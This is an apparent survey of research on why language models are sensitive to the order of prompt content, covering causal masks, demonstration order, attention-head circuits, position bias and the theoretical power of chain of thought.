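The most direct test of the mask is the experiment in which Ok and Lee moved the passage in multiple-choice reading questions. The average gap in favour of putting it first was 14.72 points, in 21 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. One can write their explanation as an equation, with $Q$ for the question, $O$ for the options, $C$ for a passage that comes after them, and $h_O$ for the vectors at the options:

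$$I(h_O;\, C \mid Q, O) = 0$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one variable reveals nothing about the other. The equation holds for any weights, but whether it explains the gap has to be tested empirically.

The main alternative explanation is that models are unfamiliar with the passage-last format. Ok and Lee tested this by comparing models before and after instruction tuning, and by adding five demonstrations of the format to the prompt. The demonstrations raised accuracy by only 3.1 points on average, but by 11.1 points in the smallest Qwen3 model and 8.8 in the smallest Gemma model, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the gap in some models.

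They also compared models with different masks. Their most striking result, a gap of almost exactly zero in BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, is uninformative. These models have no causal mask, but they also scored only 21% to 24% on four-option questions, where guessing gives 25%. A model with chance-level accuracy will show no gap, whatever causes the gap in other models.

Flan-T5 models, which process the whole prompt without a causal mask, averaged between 49% and 77%, with a mean gap of 2.3 points between the two orders. Dream, a 7-billion-parameter model that generates text by gradually filling in blanks and can attend in both directions, scored about 78% in either order. It scored about 62% without the passage, so it used the passage in both positions. FalconMamba, which processes text strictly from left to right but has no attention, had a gap of over 18 points. These results suggest that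 the one-way flow of information matters, rather than attention in particular, but the models also differ in training.

Interventions on a single model avoid that problem. Ok and Lee tried three, and their results look different when averaged separately for each model family:

| Family | Gap between orders (points) | Passage first, options blocked from attending to it | Passage last, option vectors patched | Passage last, options repeated after it |
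|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (6 models) | 13.0 | −12.6 | −1.0 | +7.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 and 3 (11 models) | 15.7 | −40.1 | +9.2 | +7.4 |
| Gemma 2 (4 models) | 14.4 | −11.5 | +7.5 | +11.2 |
| All 21 | 14.7 | −26.8 | +6.0 | +8.2 |

If the mask explains the gap, blocking attention from the options to the passage should cost about as much as putting the passage last. In the Llama and Gemma models it roughly does, which is good evidence for the explanation. In the Qwen models it costs far more. Qwen2.5-3B scored 24.5% on science questions with this attention blocked, but 93.3% on the same questions with the passage last. The intervention must have disrupted this model in some further way, so the average drop of 26.8 points overstates the effect of the mask. (Ok and Lee's main text gives drops of 25 to 28 points for every family, which their model-by-model results contradict.)

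To test the reverse, Ok and Lee ran the passage-last prompt but replaced the options' vectors in the middle and later layers with those from the passage-first run. This patching recovered more than half of the gap in the Qwen and Gemma models but did not help the Llama models. Repeating the options after the passage helped all 21 models. But it also puts the options right before the answer, which may be the format models know best from training, so we can't tell from this result whether the gap comes from the mask or from an unfamiliar format.

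Chain of thought halved the average gap to 7.47 points. Ok and Lee attribute this to the new tokens, which can attend to both the passage and the options. However, accuracy fell in both orders, from 69.3% to 58.1% with the passage first and from 54.5% to 50.6% with it last. The scoring method also changed, from comparing option probabilities to parsing written answers. The result for Gemini 3 Flash is clearer because the scoring stayed the same. Chain of thought raised its accuracy with the passage last from 75.5% to 90.9% and shrank the gap from 11.8 points to 2.0.

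Some details also don't follow from the mask. For example, the gap was 22.4 points when the correct option was A but only 9.9 when it was D. In the passage-last order, all four options come before the passage, so the mask blocks attention to it equally for each of them.

The causal mask doesn't determine which order is worse. Ok and Lee argue that when the passage comes last, the model can compare the options with the evidence only at the final token. But the passage's tokens can attend to the question and options before them, so a model could mark the relevant sentences while processing the passage. In either order, the part that comes first is processed without information about the part that follows. The models do better with the passage first because of their weights.

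On other tasks, accuracy can suffer when the question comes after the material it asks about. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, gave models a list of 50 names followed by a request for the 25th. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite got 21% right when the prompt contained the list and question once, and 97% when it contained both twice. The second copy of the list comes after the first copy of the question, so the vectors at its names can contain information about what the question asks for.

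Leviathan and colleagues ran 70 such comparisons across seven commercial models. Repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of them (at a lenient 10% level) and significantly reduced it in none. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops didn't help. In multiple-choice questions, repetition helped more when the options came before the question, as the mask explanation predicts. When the models reasoned in writing, repetition rarely made a difference, perhaps because they often restate the question anyway. Widjaja, Kim and colleagues found in *PARTREP* (2026) that repeating only the least predictable tokens preserves most of the benefit.

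### Models without a causal mask on the demonstrations

Demonstrations all have the same form, so it is less obvious what a model loses when one comes first. The causal mask still makes a demonstration's vectors depend on what comes before it and not on what comes after. In a prefix language model, by contrast, every prompt token can attend to the whole prompt, and the mask applies only to the answer.

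In *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models*, Xiang, Yan and colleagues (2024) compared causal and prefix models by presenting ten demonstrations in 20 random orders. They took the questions each model answered correctly in most orders and measured the share it got wrong in at least one order. For rating film reviews on a five-point scale, this share was 45% to 58% for four causal models and 7% to 19% for three prefix models. For MMLU exam questions, it was 18% to 25% for the causal models and 10% to 11% for the prefix models.

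Xiang and colleagues also moved one demonstration through the list and compared its vectors at different positions. Their similarity was typically above 0.90 in the prefix model Flan-T5-XL, but fell as low as 0.55 in a causal Llama 2 model, where the vectors differed most when the demonstration came first. One would expect this pattern from the causal mask. But the prefix and causal models come from different developers and were trained differently, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference in accuracy is due to the mask. Some of the prefix models' answers also changed with the order. Since these models have no mask on the prompt, those changes can only come from their position encoding.

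Xiang and colleagues fine-tuned causal models to give a demonstration similar vectors regardless of its position in the prompt. This made the models less sensitive to order on five benchmarks without changing the causal attention mask. The size of the order effect therefore depends on the weights as well as the mask.

In *Rethinking Invariance in In-Context Learning*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that only three attention masks on the demonstrations can remove the order effect for any weights. Every demonstration must attend to all the demonstrations, only to itself, or to all except itself. The position encoding must also treat each demonstration as a separate text, so that none is nearer to the question than another.

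Removing the effect in this way usually has drawbacks. During training, a causal model predicts the label of every demonstration from what comes before it, so it learns from many predictions per prompt. If the demonstrations can all attend to one another, the model can copy each label instead of predicting it, which makes those predictions useless for training. Only the mask that limits each demonstration to itself prevents this, but it also prevents each demonstration's vectors from drawing on the others. Fang and colleagues think these drawbacks explain why earlier order-blind designs often performed worse than ordinary causal models.

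The paper's own design, InvICL, avoids both problems by including every demonstration twice. The first copy of each demonstration attends only to itself. The second attends to the first copies of all the other demonstrations, but not to its own. The new question then attends to the second copies. InvICL outperformed ordinary causal models on most of the tasks tested. In one experiment, which trained models from scratch to infer a linear function from input-output pairs, InvICL learned faster and performed better on lists longer than those in training. Because InvICL ignores order whatever its weights are, it confirms that the order of demonstrations can affect the answer only through the mask and the position encoding.

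An ordinary causal model could achieve the same if it could first sort its demonstrations into a standard order. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (Alur, Hays and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified causal transformer can't do this within the list itself, even if the prompt states exactly how to undo the shuffle. For any weights, any number of layers and any shuffle that changes the order, there is some list that the model fails to restore. Undoing a shuffle means moving at least one item from a later place to an earlier one, and the causal mask blocks this. Two layers are enough if the mask is removed. They are also enough with the mask if blank tokens follow the list, because the model can then write the sorted list there.

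The theorem of Alur and colleagues is narrower than its title suggests. It rules out one way of becoming insensitive to order, but it doesn't prove that causal models have to be sensitive. The simplified model has only attention layers, and the proof requires the restored list to appear in the positions of the original tokens. A model could ignore the order without restoring it. For example, its weights could make each demonstration attend almost entirely to itself, which is close to one of Fang and colleagues' order-blind patterns.

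### The extra influence of early tokens

The three-token example also shows that earlier tokens have more influence. After two layers, 61% of c's value comes from the first token's input, 28% from the second's and only 11% from c's own. The first token contributes directly, and again through every later token that has already averaged it in. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a network with only masked attention and weights of limited size, the first token's share approaches 100% as layers are added.

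Real models don't go that far, mainly because the residual stream preserves each token's own vector. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, worked out what happens before training, when the weights are random and attention is almost uniform. Let $x$ be a token's position as a fraction of the prompt's length and $H$ the number of layers. Without the residual stream, the token's influence on the last token is

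$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln \frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

In the theory, every position has an influence of 1 on the final vector when there is one layer, so position makes no difference. With two layers, the influence is 2.3 a tenth of the way into the prompt and 0.1 nine tenths of the way in. Adding the residual stream produces a separate spike at the last token. Chowdhury measured how strongly a small change at each position would change the final vector in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 network. The results matched the theory with a rank correlation of 0.99, and removing the rotary encoding barely changed them.

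Chowdhury proposes that this causes the "lost in the middle" effect, in which models use facts at the beginning and end of a long text better than facts in the middle. The prediction is different for demonstrations, because the spike is at the last token of the new question and influence only falls before it. An untrained network should therefore be influenced most by the first demonstration and least by the last. This fits Pham and colleagues' finding that the first demonstration usually matters more. But trained heads can favour late demonstrations. Gao and Gao found such heads in their circuit, along with other heads that cancel the preference.

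*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) describes trained models by combining three tendencies. The mask shifts influence towards early tokens, while a stronger residual stream shifts it towards recent ones, as does any position encoding that favours nearby tokens. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the paper's calculation differed from the measured influence by an average of 0.09, compared with 0.62 for a calculation without the residual stream. But it uses attention patterns and residual strengths from the trained models, so it shows how the architecture turns these into influence over many layers and doesn't predict the influence from the architecture alone.

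The training task can also produce a similar pattern. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, trained small models from scratch to recall lists of 64 words. Models that had to recall the whole list tended to start from its beginning, and models that had to recall only the last few words favoured the end. GPT-2 models trained on both tasks recalled the middle worst. A T5 model, which has no causal mask on the list, showed no preference for early words when trained to recall the whole list. A recurrent network, which has no attention but processes the list in one direction as GPT-2 does, did show this preference. The preference for early words seems to need both one-way processing and a task that requires recalling the whole list, while the preference for recent words came from the task.

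*An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026) concludes from a mathematical analysis that masking and residual connections don't always produce the pattern. Early tokens gain an advantage only if their contributions don't cancel out across layers and texts.

### Why the architecture can't rank the orders

Even an exact theory of how much influence each position in the prompt has would not tell us the best order for a set of demonstrations, because the mask and the position encoding work the same way whatever the text says. Suppose the architecture guaranteed that the first demonstration had twice the influence of the last. Swapping the two could then change the answer, but whether it helped would depend on what the weights do with their content, since extra influence makes a good demonstration more useful and a misleading one more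 harmful.

Parts of a prompt that differ in kind allow a stronger prediction. The mask alone implies that answer options will lack information about a later passage, and that a list of names will lack information about a later question. If the model needs that information at those tokens, the order will reduce accuracy. Blocking the information should then reproduce the loss, and restoring it should reduce the loss. The Llama and Gemma results and the repeated list of names fit this prediction, so the architecture explains at least part of the effect of ordering such blocks. The prediction is still conditional, because the weights determine where in the prompt a model compares pieces of information.

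## How do trained weights strengthen or cancel the order effect?

The architecture lets order affect the answer, but the weights determine whether early or late demonstrations count for more. Gao and Gao traced this in the circuit that labels sentences, in most detail in Qwen3-4B and in less detail in SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. One group of attention heads copies labels from the demonstrations and gives more weight to late ones. Another group lowers the probability of the latest label. The two effects roughly cancel on average, but not on individual prompts.

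### How the circuit finds a label

To label a new sentence, the model needs the class of each earlier sentence and the label that followed it. Gao and Gao found both in the residual stream at the label token. The class affects the label token's key, which determines how much attention the label gets. The label's identity is in the value, which attention copies.

They used patching to separate the effects of the values and keys. Swapping "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt shifted Qwen's preference between the labels by 7.18 nats. They then reran the original prompt and inserted activations from the swapped prompt at the label tokens, in eight heads that match classes especially sharply. Inserting the values reproduced 2.16 nats of the shift, while inserting the keys moved the preference 0.56 nats in the opposite direction.

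In another test, they kept the labels but replaced one sentence with a sentence of the other class, which shifted the preference by 2.87 nats. This time the keys of the eight heads reproduced 0.55 nats of the shift, and the values reproduced none of it. A replacement sentence of the same class changed the margin by only 0.08 nats, so the circuit uses the sentence's class, not its exact wording.

Gao and Gao call the middle-layer heads that store these classes "writers". The evidence for these heads as a group is stronger than the evidence for individual heads. Twenty of them together carry between 64% and 92% of the effect, but removing six did no more damage than removing six random heads from the same layers.

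At the end of the prompt, other heads compute the class of the new sentence. In Qwen, two of them account for 40% of the effect of changing that class. The reader heads then attend to labels stored with that class. When Gao and Gao changed a class in fresh prompts, about 60% of the effect on the answer passed through twenty of the roughly ninety reader heads.

In Qwen, the reader heads copy a label mainly when some label has appeared more than once. The model gives the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60% to 80% with two, and 96% with six. Sixteen heads in early layers detect repeated labels, and later heads gather this information into a signal in the residual stream at the last token. Without the signal, the readers attend mostly to the first token of the prompt and copy no label. Adding the signal by hand to prompts without repeats lowered one reader's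 attention to the first token from 91% to 37%.

This part of the account is incomplete, because removing the sixteen detectors eliminated only about half of the difference in the signal between prompts with and without repeats. But reordering the examples doesn't change which labels repeat, so this step is unlikely to be the main source of order sensitivity.

### Why late demonstrations get more attention

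The readers' attention scores depend on position as well as class. The score rises by 0.5 to 0.85 nats from the first label to the last. A match in class raises it by only 0.2 to 0.4 nats in a typical reader, so position can outweigh class.

The softmax law given earlier assigns every matching label the same score $L$. To include recency, one can add a bonus $b_j$ that grows with the position $j$ of the demonstration. The ratio of attention on matching labels to attention on the others is then

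$$\frac{\sum_{j \in \text{matching}} e^{\,b_j + L}}{\sum_{j \in \text{other}} e^{\,b_j}}$$

The following example is an illustration, not a measurement. It has one imaginary reader and ignores attention to the first token and the heads that act against the latest label. Four demonstrations get recency bonuses of 0, 0.23, 0.47 and 0.70. A demonstration gets another 0.3 if its class matches that of the new sentence, as two of the four do.

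| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Matching total | Other total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching examples first | 1.35 | 1.70 | 1.60 | 2.01 | 3.05 | 3.61 |
| Matching examples last | 1.00 | 1.26 | 2.16 | 2.72 | 4.88 | 2.26 |

Each entry is $e$ raised to the total score. If the matching examples come first, the correct label gets 46% of the attention on labels, and the reader favours the wrong one. If the same demonstrations are reordered so that the matching examples come last, the correct label gets 68%. For this reader to favour the correct label in both orders, a match would have to add more than 0.47 to the score.

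Some real readers are more selective. With two classes, the sharpest ones in Qwen put 60% to 80% of their attention on matching labels, so a match must add more to their scores. Recency would then change how strongly they favour the correct label, but would be less likely to make them favour the wrong one.

Part of the recency effect comes from position encoding. In *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, Yu and Ananiadou (2024) studied sentence classification with the labels "foo" and "bar" in two older models, Llama-7B and GPT-J. They identified twelve attention heads in each model that strongly affect the answer, then removed the influence of position from those heads' attention scores. Attention shifted from late labels to early ones, and the standard deviation of accuracy across four example orders fell by 23% in Llama and 11% in GPT-J.

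Most of the order effect therefore remained. Yu and Ananiadou suggest that earlier layers cause the rest, because the vector at the last token may already contain more information from nearby demonstrations than from distant ones. They did not test this by intervening in those layers.

Cho, Kato and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, offer another explanation. They placed the same text after different numbers of demonstrations in Llama 3 70B and found that its vectors were more similar when the positions were closer together. The pattern also held when they compared two different texts. A late demonstration may therefore resemble the new sentence partly because it is nearby, and so attract more attention. This could account for some of the effect that Yu and Ananiadou could not remove, but the evidence comes from measuring similarity,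 not from an intervention.

### The heads that act against the latest label

Qwen has 24 heads in its upper layers that lower the probability of the label the model has just seen. Gao and Gao call them brakes. Removing all 24 raised the average margin by 1.39 nats, nearly tripling it, while removing 24 random heads raised it by 0.22. Without the brakes, the model also favoured whichever label came last.

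Cancelling recency can't be the brakes' only effect. If they acted only against the last label, removing them would help when that label was correct and hurt when it was wrong, and these effects should roughly cancel over many prompts with balanced labels. The large average gain from removing the brakes suggests that they also suppress the correct label in general. This would fit Gao and Gao's comparison with heads in other circuits that lower the probability of whatever the model is copying.

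Gao and Gao conclude that the brakes keep the model neutral about order with twelve demonstrations. The more informative evidence comes from comparing prompts by the position of their last matching demonstration. With the brakes in place, this position made little overall difference to the margin, but without them, the margin was higher when a matching demonstration came last. Shuffling the demonstrations also leaves the average margin unchanged, but this is weak evidence. If the original order was already random, shuffling only produces another random order, and the average should stay the same in any model.

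The balance also depends on the number of demonstrations. With six, the components that suppress the latest label outweigh those that favor it, so the model is biased against that label. With twelve, the two effects roughly cancel. A rule such as "put the most relevant example last" could therefore help at one prompt length and have no effect, or do harm, at another.

Even with twelve demonstrations, the cancellation holds only on average. Shuffling shifts the margin by more than one nat on half of the prompts, and the average margin is only 0.68 nats, so a new order can easily reverse an answer. The circuit shows which heads pull in each direction, but Gao and Gao do not use it to predict the best order for a particular prompt.

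They tried to find out what makes the brakes strong by fine-tuning one copy of Qwen on prompts with many demonstrations and another on prompts with few. They expected the first copy to develop stronger brakes, because recency lowers accuracy in long prompts. But removing the brakes raised the margin by 1.32 nats in that copy and by 1.44 in the other, a difference well within the uncertainty. In both copies, removing the readers did about three times as much damage as before fine-tuning, so the training had strengthened the readers instead.

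The fine-tuning lasted only 400 steps, and the model was already close to neutral with twelve demonstrations, so there may have been little recency to correct. The result is evidence against the idea that brakes on recency develop quickly whenever recency hurts performance. It doesn't show how they developed during the original training.

### Which parts does the architecture force?

Gao and Gao say they would count their account as refuted if another model did the task without the links that they class as forced by the architecture. These are the main entries in their comparison of forced and trained links:

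| Part of the circuit | Their category | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label identity in the label token's value | Forced | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sentence class in the label token's key | Forced | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repeat signal lowers attention to the first token | Forced (direction only) | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
| Many readers, none of them essential | Forced | Yes | Yes | Yes |
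| Heads that compute the new sentence's class | Training | Mainly two | Many | Many |
| Heads that detect repeated labels | Training | Sixteen | Present | Weak effect |
| Brakes | Training | 24 heads | Present | 24 heads, clear only as a group |
| Order preference changes between 6 and 12 demonstrations | Training | Yes | Yes, mostly through three heads | Not tested |

Some of the entries marked as forced depend on training too. For example, Gao and Gao argue that the model needs many readers because no single head in Qwen changes the margin by more than 0.2 nats directly. If $M$ is the margin and $\beta$ the most that one head can contribute, the number of contributing heads is at least

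$$\left\lceil \frac{M}{\beta} \right\rceil$$

Since each head in Qwen contributes at most 0.2 nats, a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. That limit was measured in Qwen's trained weights and does not follow from its architecture. Gao and Gao also trained a small four-layer transformer on a synthetic version of the task, and it needed only one or two reader heads.

The limited output of each head also can't fully explain why Qwen has so many main readers. Removing seventeen of the twenty lowered the margin by 0.89 nats. Multiplying the output of the remaining three by four recovered only about half of that loss, and multiplying it by eight made matters worse, so the seventeen heads must contribute something that the three lack.

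The repeat signal is a result of training, and nothing in the architecture requires it to exist. The architecture does limit how it can affect attention. Because of the causal mask, a signal present only at the last token cannot change the keys at earlier tokens, so it can change where a reader attends only by changing that reader's query.

Small transformers developed no repeat signal in six training runs where copying a matching label was always correct. Gao and Gao then changed the training data so that the answer was predictable only when a label had repeated. The models learned the task in four of five new runs, and developed the signal in all four. The architecture was the same in every run, so the difference came from the training data.

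The forced links determine almost nothing about the order effect itself. They don't require readers to favour late labels, brakes to exist, or the two to balance.

### How the balance differs between models

The same kinds of heads appear in all three families, but their strength and arrangement differ. In SmolLM3, three heads account for most of the order preference. In Llama, a search that tested heads one at a time would have missed the brakes, because removing any single head changed the margin by at most 0.12 nats. Removing 24 brakes together raised the margin by 1.90 nats, compared with 0.12 for 24 random heads.

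The models also differ in the route from the readers to the answer. In Qwen and SmolLM3, about two thirds of the readers' effect passes through heads and feed-forward networks in the last six layers. In Llama, blocking the corresponding route removed none of the effect, so its readers seem to influence the answer directly.

Gao and Gao also counted readers and brakes in four sizes of Qwen3. They removed heads one at a time and added up the effects:

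| Model size | Readers' total effect (nats) | Brakes' total effect (nats) | Brakes ÷ readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 2.08 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| 1.7B | 2.60 | 1.21 | 0.47 |
| 4B | 4.69 | 3.76 | 0.80 |
| 8B | 5.94 | 3.27 | 0.55 |

They had predicted that the brakes would grow steadily with model size, but the total fell between 4B and 8B. The changing ratio might help explain why Lu and colleagues found that a good order for one model was often bad for another size in the same family. This is only a possibility, because the comparison of sizes measured the heads' effects on the margin, not how the margin changed with order.

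Instruction tuning left the circuit largely in place in the one model tested. Gao and Gao identified 189 heads in the base version of Qwen3-4B, then replaced the outputs of all other heads at the last token of the instruction-tuned version. With real words as labels, the 189 heads preserved 79% of the part of the margin that follows the demonstrations, although the results of such tests depend on what replaces the other heads' outputs.

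The account covers short sentences, two classes, up to twelve demonstrations and models of up to 8 billion parameters. The softmax law already failed at eighteen demonstrations, so the recency values from twelve may not hold for much longer prompts, such as the 128 worked solutions that Chung and colleagues used.

The circuit also works only for classes that the model already represents. On tasks such as telling words apart by their third letter, adding demonstrations didn't help because no usable class reached the label tokens. When Gao and Gao wrote the class into the model by hand on one such task, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%. If the class is missing, no order of the demonstrations should make the circuit work.

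### Circuits for other tasks

Cho and colleagues had earlier described a similar circuit in Llama 3 and Falcon models. In their account, the model encodes each text, merges the encoding with the label that follows, and then copies labels from texts similar to the new one. They tested these steps by blocking attention between particular tokens. In Llama 3 8B, accuracy was 68.6% with four demonstrations and 50.7% with none. Blocking attention from the last token to all the labels lowered the four-demonstration accuracy only to 58.3%, so the demonstrations must also help by some route that bypasses the labels.

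The labels in these tests were mostly meaningful, such as "positive" and "negative". A model can often choose between such labels without learning anything from the demonstrations, so it relies less on the copying circuit than it does with Gao and Gao's prompts.

Cho and colleagues also found that models encode a text better when other demonstrations come before it, and that the improvement is largest for texts to which the model assigns low probability. They suggest this is why some researchers get better results by ordering demonstrations from easy to hard. If so, order matters even before the model compares anything, because later demonstrations benefit from earlier ones and the causal mask prevents the reverse.

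In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) tested how much the connections between demonstrations matter in Gemma-2 2B, using five tasks that included naming a country's capital and putting a verb into the past tense. They allowed information to pass only from each input to its own output, and from the outputs and the new input to the last token. On three tasks, the model kept at least 85% of its normal accuracy. On the other two, capitalising words and naming capitals, it kept less than 60%.

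With ten demonstrations, adding connections from earlier demonstrations to later ones restored at least 90% of normal accuracy. These connections mostly carried information about the kind of input and output, such as the fact that the answers were cities. Order can also affect the answer through these connections, separately from the readers' bias toward recent demonstrations.

The connections between demonstrations mattered most when some demonstrations were ambiguous. The past tense of "put" is also "put", so that demonstration fits both the past-tense task and a task that copies the input. When seven of the ten demonstrations were ambiguous, the full model was still 95% accurate. Without the connections, accuracy fell to 56%, and most errors were copies of the input.

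Bakalova and colleagues then tested which examples benefited from the connections. When they replaced the activations at the clear examples with ones from a prompt that contained only clear examples, accuracy fell drastically, even though the new activations also came from a valid past-tense prompt. The same replacement at the ambiguous examples had little effect. Clear examples can apparently outweigh ambiguous ones only if their activations reflect the presence of the ambiguous ones. Because of the causal mask, those activations can reflect only ambiguous examples that come earlier. This suggests that clear examples should work better near the end of such a prompt than at the beginning.

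Unlike the heads in Gao and Gao's circuit, those in the Gemma circuit did not favour demonstrations that resembled the new input. When Bakalova and colleagues replaced the queries or keys at the final step with those from other prompts for the same task, accuracy hardly changed. The tasks may explain the difference. When the task is to name a country's capital, every demonstration illustrates the same rule, so any of them is useful. But with two classes and arbitrary labels, only demonstrations from the new input's class have the right label.

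For tasks with a single rule, attention heads at the last token can combine the demonstrations into a function vector that represents the task. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) finds that each demonstration makes a roughly additive contribution to this vector, with a weight that depends on the context. Since a sum is the same in any order, order can matter in this account only if it changes the weights or the contributions, for example if earlier demonstrations altered the vectors at later ones.

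### When demonstrations conflict

Order matters more when the demonstrations disagree, because the model must then give some of them more influence than others. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) changed the rule in one demonstration and left the rest correct. The model had to infer an arithmetic operation in one task and the meanings of invented words in the other. Across four models, one wrong demonstration lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by as much as 58. Accuracy fell even when seven of the eight demonstrations were correct.

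The size of the loss depended on the position of the wrong demonstration. When that demonstration caused a new error in the arithmetic task, the model usually applied the wrong rule instead of giving an arbitrary answer. This accounted for 81% of such errors in Qwen3-4B and 71% in Llama-3.2-3B.

A recency effect as strong as the one in the worked example would be too weak to cause this. If the bonus rises evenly from 0 to 0.70 over eight demonstrations, the last one gets 17% of the attention instead of an equal share of 12.5%. That is not enough to outweigh seven correct demonstrations, so some other part of the model must amplify the conflict.

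Jiao and colleagues looked for the attention heads responsible and found two groups. Heads in the first group, mostly in early and middle layers, attend strongly to particular positions and change their output when the demonstration there is wrong. Heads in the second group, in late layers, give less support to the correct rule when the prompt contains a wrong demonstration. Removing eight heads of the first group improved Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on prompts with a wrong demonstration, a relative gain of 11%. In Qwen3-4B, removing either group improved accuracy by no more than 2%. Removing the first group also made the loss of accuracy depend somewhat less on the wrong demonstration's position. These heads contribute to the position effect, but in some models they account for only a small part of the lost accuracy.

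*Task Schema and Binding* (Kim, 2025) distinguishes recognising the type of task, such as matching people with sports, from remembering which answer belongs to which input. In eight of eleven failures to remember the right answer, the model attended to a recent demonstration and copied the wrong answer. None of the eleven errors was the answer the model would have given without demonstrations. Eleven cases are too few to show how common each cause is, but they suggest that recency can cause errors even when the demonstrations don't contradict one another.

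Earlier demonstrations can interfere too, and training affects how much. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to predict the values of linear and quadratic functions from examples. They then gave the models linear examples, followed by quadratic examples and a quadratic question. The error usually grew with the number of linear examples. Adding quadratic examples reduced the error, but each one helped less than the one before.

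The models differed in the order of their training tasks. Those trained on linear functions first and then only on quadratic ones recovered fastest. Those trained on both in random order recovered least, and those trained on a mixed schedule fell in between. All the models shared one architecture, so the architecture can't explain these differences.

But the models that recovered fastest did much worse when Rød and colleagues reversed the prompt, putting quadratic examples first and asking a linear question. This shows that they had not learned a general ability to ignore outdated examples. They had probably recovered quickly in the original test because they had trained most recently on quadratic functions. None of the models had seen a switch between tasks within a single sequence during training, so they had no chance to learn when to discard earlier examples.

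## What does the architecture say about chain of thought?

The number of layers limits how many sequential operations a transformer can carry out in a single forward pass. Each layer works on the output of the layer below, so in a model with 80 layers, a calculation whose steps depend on one another has to fit into those 80 layers. A longer prompt gives the model more vectors to process in parallel, but no extra layers.

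Writing out steps lifts this limit because the first layer of each new pass receives the token produced by the last layer of the previous pass. If a model with $L$ layers writes $T$ tokens before its answer, the longest possible chain of dependent layers grows from $L$ to $L(T+1)$. Later passes can also attend to vectors from earlier passes, but each layer can use only what lower layers produced. Only the written token therefore carries information from the last layer back to the first, and with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, it carries at most 17 bits.

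This shows that written steps make longer calculations possible. It is harder to show that a particular problem needs them, because a model might be able to do the same work in parallel.

### The classes TC0 and P

For inputs of one fixed length, a large enough network could store every answer. Theorists therefore study how transformers behave as inputs get longer but the number of layers stays the same. They compare transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output.

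TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of some fixed depth can solve, however long the input. The number of gates may grow at most polynomially with the input length $n$, meaning no faster than some fixed power of $n$. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority (whether more than half of the inputs are 1), and each gate can take any number of inputs. Multiplying two long numbers is in TC0, and so is parity, which asks whether a string contains an odd number of ones. AC0 is a smaller class, defined by the same kind of circuits without majority gates.

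P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, even if the steps must be done one after another. Every problem in TC0 is also in P.

The main theorems state which problems a transformer can solve with a given number of written steps. They also depend on the precision of its numbers and on the type of attention. In averaging hard attention, an idealised version, a head divides its attention equally among the best-matching tokens and ignores all others. The table follows the survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta:

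| Written steps | Bits per number | Attention | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fixed | Softmax | Only problems in AC0 |
| None | About $\log n$ | Softmax | Only problems in TC0 |
| About $\log n$ | Fixed | Softmax | Only problems in AC0 |
| About $\log n$ | About $\log n$ | Softmax | Only problems in TC0 |
| About $n$ | About $\log n$ | Averaging hard | Only problems solvable in roughly quadratic time |
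| Polynomial in $n$ | About $\log n$ | Averaging hard | Exactly the problems in P |

The proofs for transformers that answer without writing intermediate steps replace each part of a layer with a small circuit and stack these circuits, so a fixed number of layers gives a circuit of fixed depth. The circuit needs majority gates because attention can average over all $n$ tokens.

### Why a few steps add nothing and many steps add a lot

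*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) gives a short proof that about $\log n$ steps don't lead out of TC0. If each step writes one of $|\Sigma|$ symbols, the number of possible chains of $c \log_2 n$ steps is

$$|\Sigma|^{\,c \log_2 n} = n^{\,c \log_2 |\Sigma|}$$

which is polynomial in $n$. A circuit can therefore check every possible chain at the same time. For each one, it tests whether every symbol is the one the transformer would have written at that point, and it then uses the answer from the chain that passes. With two symbols and an input of 1,024 tokens, there are only 1,024 chains of ten steps.

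With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about $10^{51}$ possible chains of ten tokens. That number still counts as polynomial, but no one could build a circuit that large. The theorem therefore doesn't show that writing ten tokens is useless to a real model.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved the result about P by comparing transformers with Turing machines, simple formal models of a computer that read and write symbols on a tape. If $t(n)$ is the number of written steps, then

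$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \;\subseteq\; \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \;\subseteq\; \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}(t(n)^2 + n^2)$$

$\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ contains the problems that some transformer can solve with $t(n)$ chain-of-thought steps, and $\mathsf{TIME}(t(n))$ contains those that a Turing machine can solve in time $t(n)$. The tilde means the bound ignores logarithmic factors. If $t(n)$ can be any polynomial, both ends of the formula equal P.

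For the left half, the transformer writes one token for each step of the machine, recording the machine's state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To get the tape symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up all the moves so far to calculate that position, then finds the last symbol the machine wrote there.

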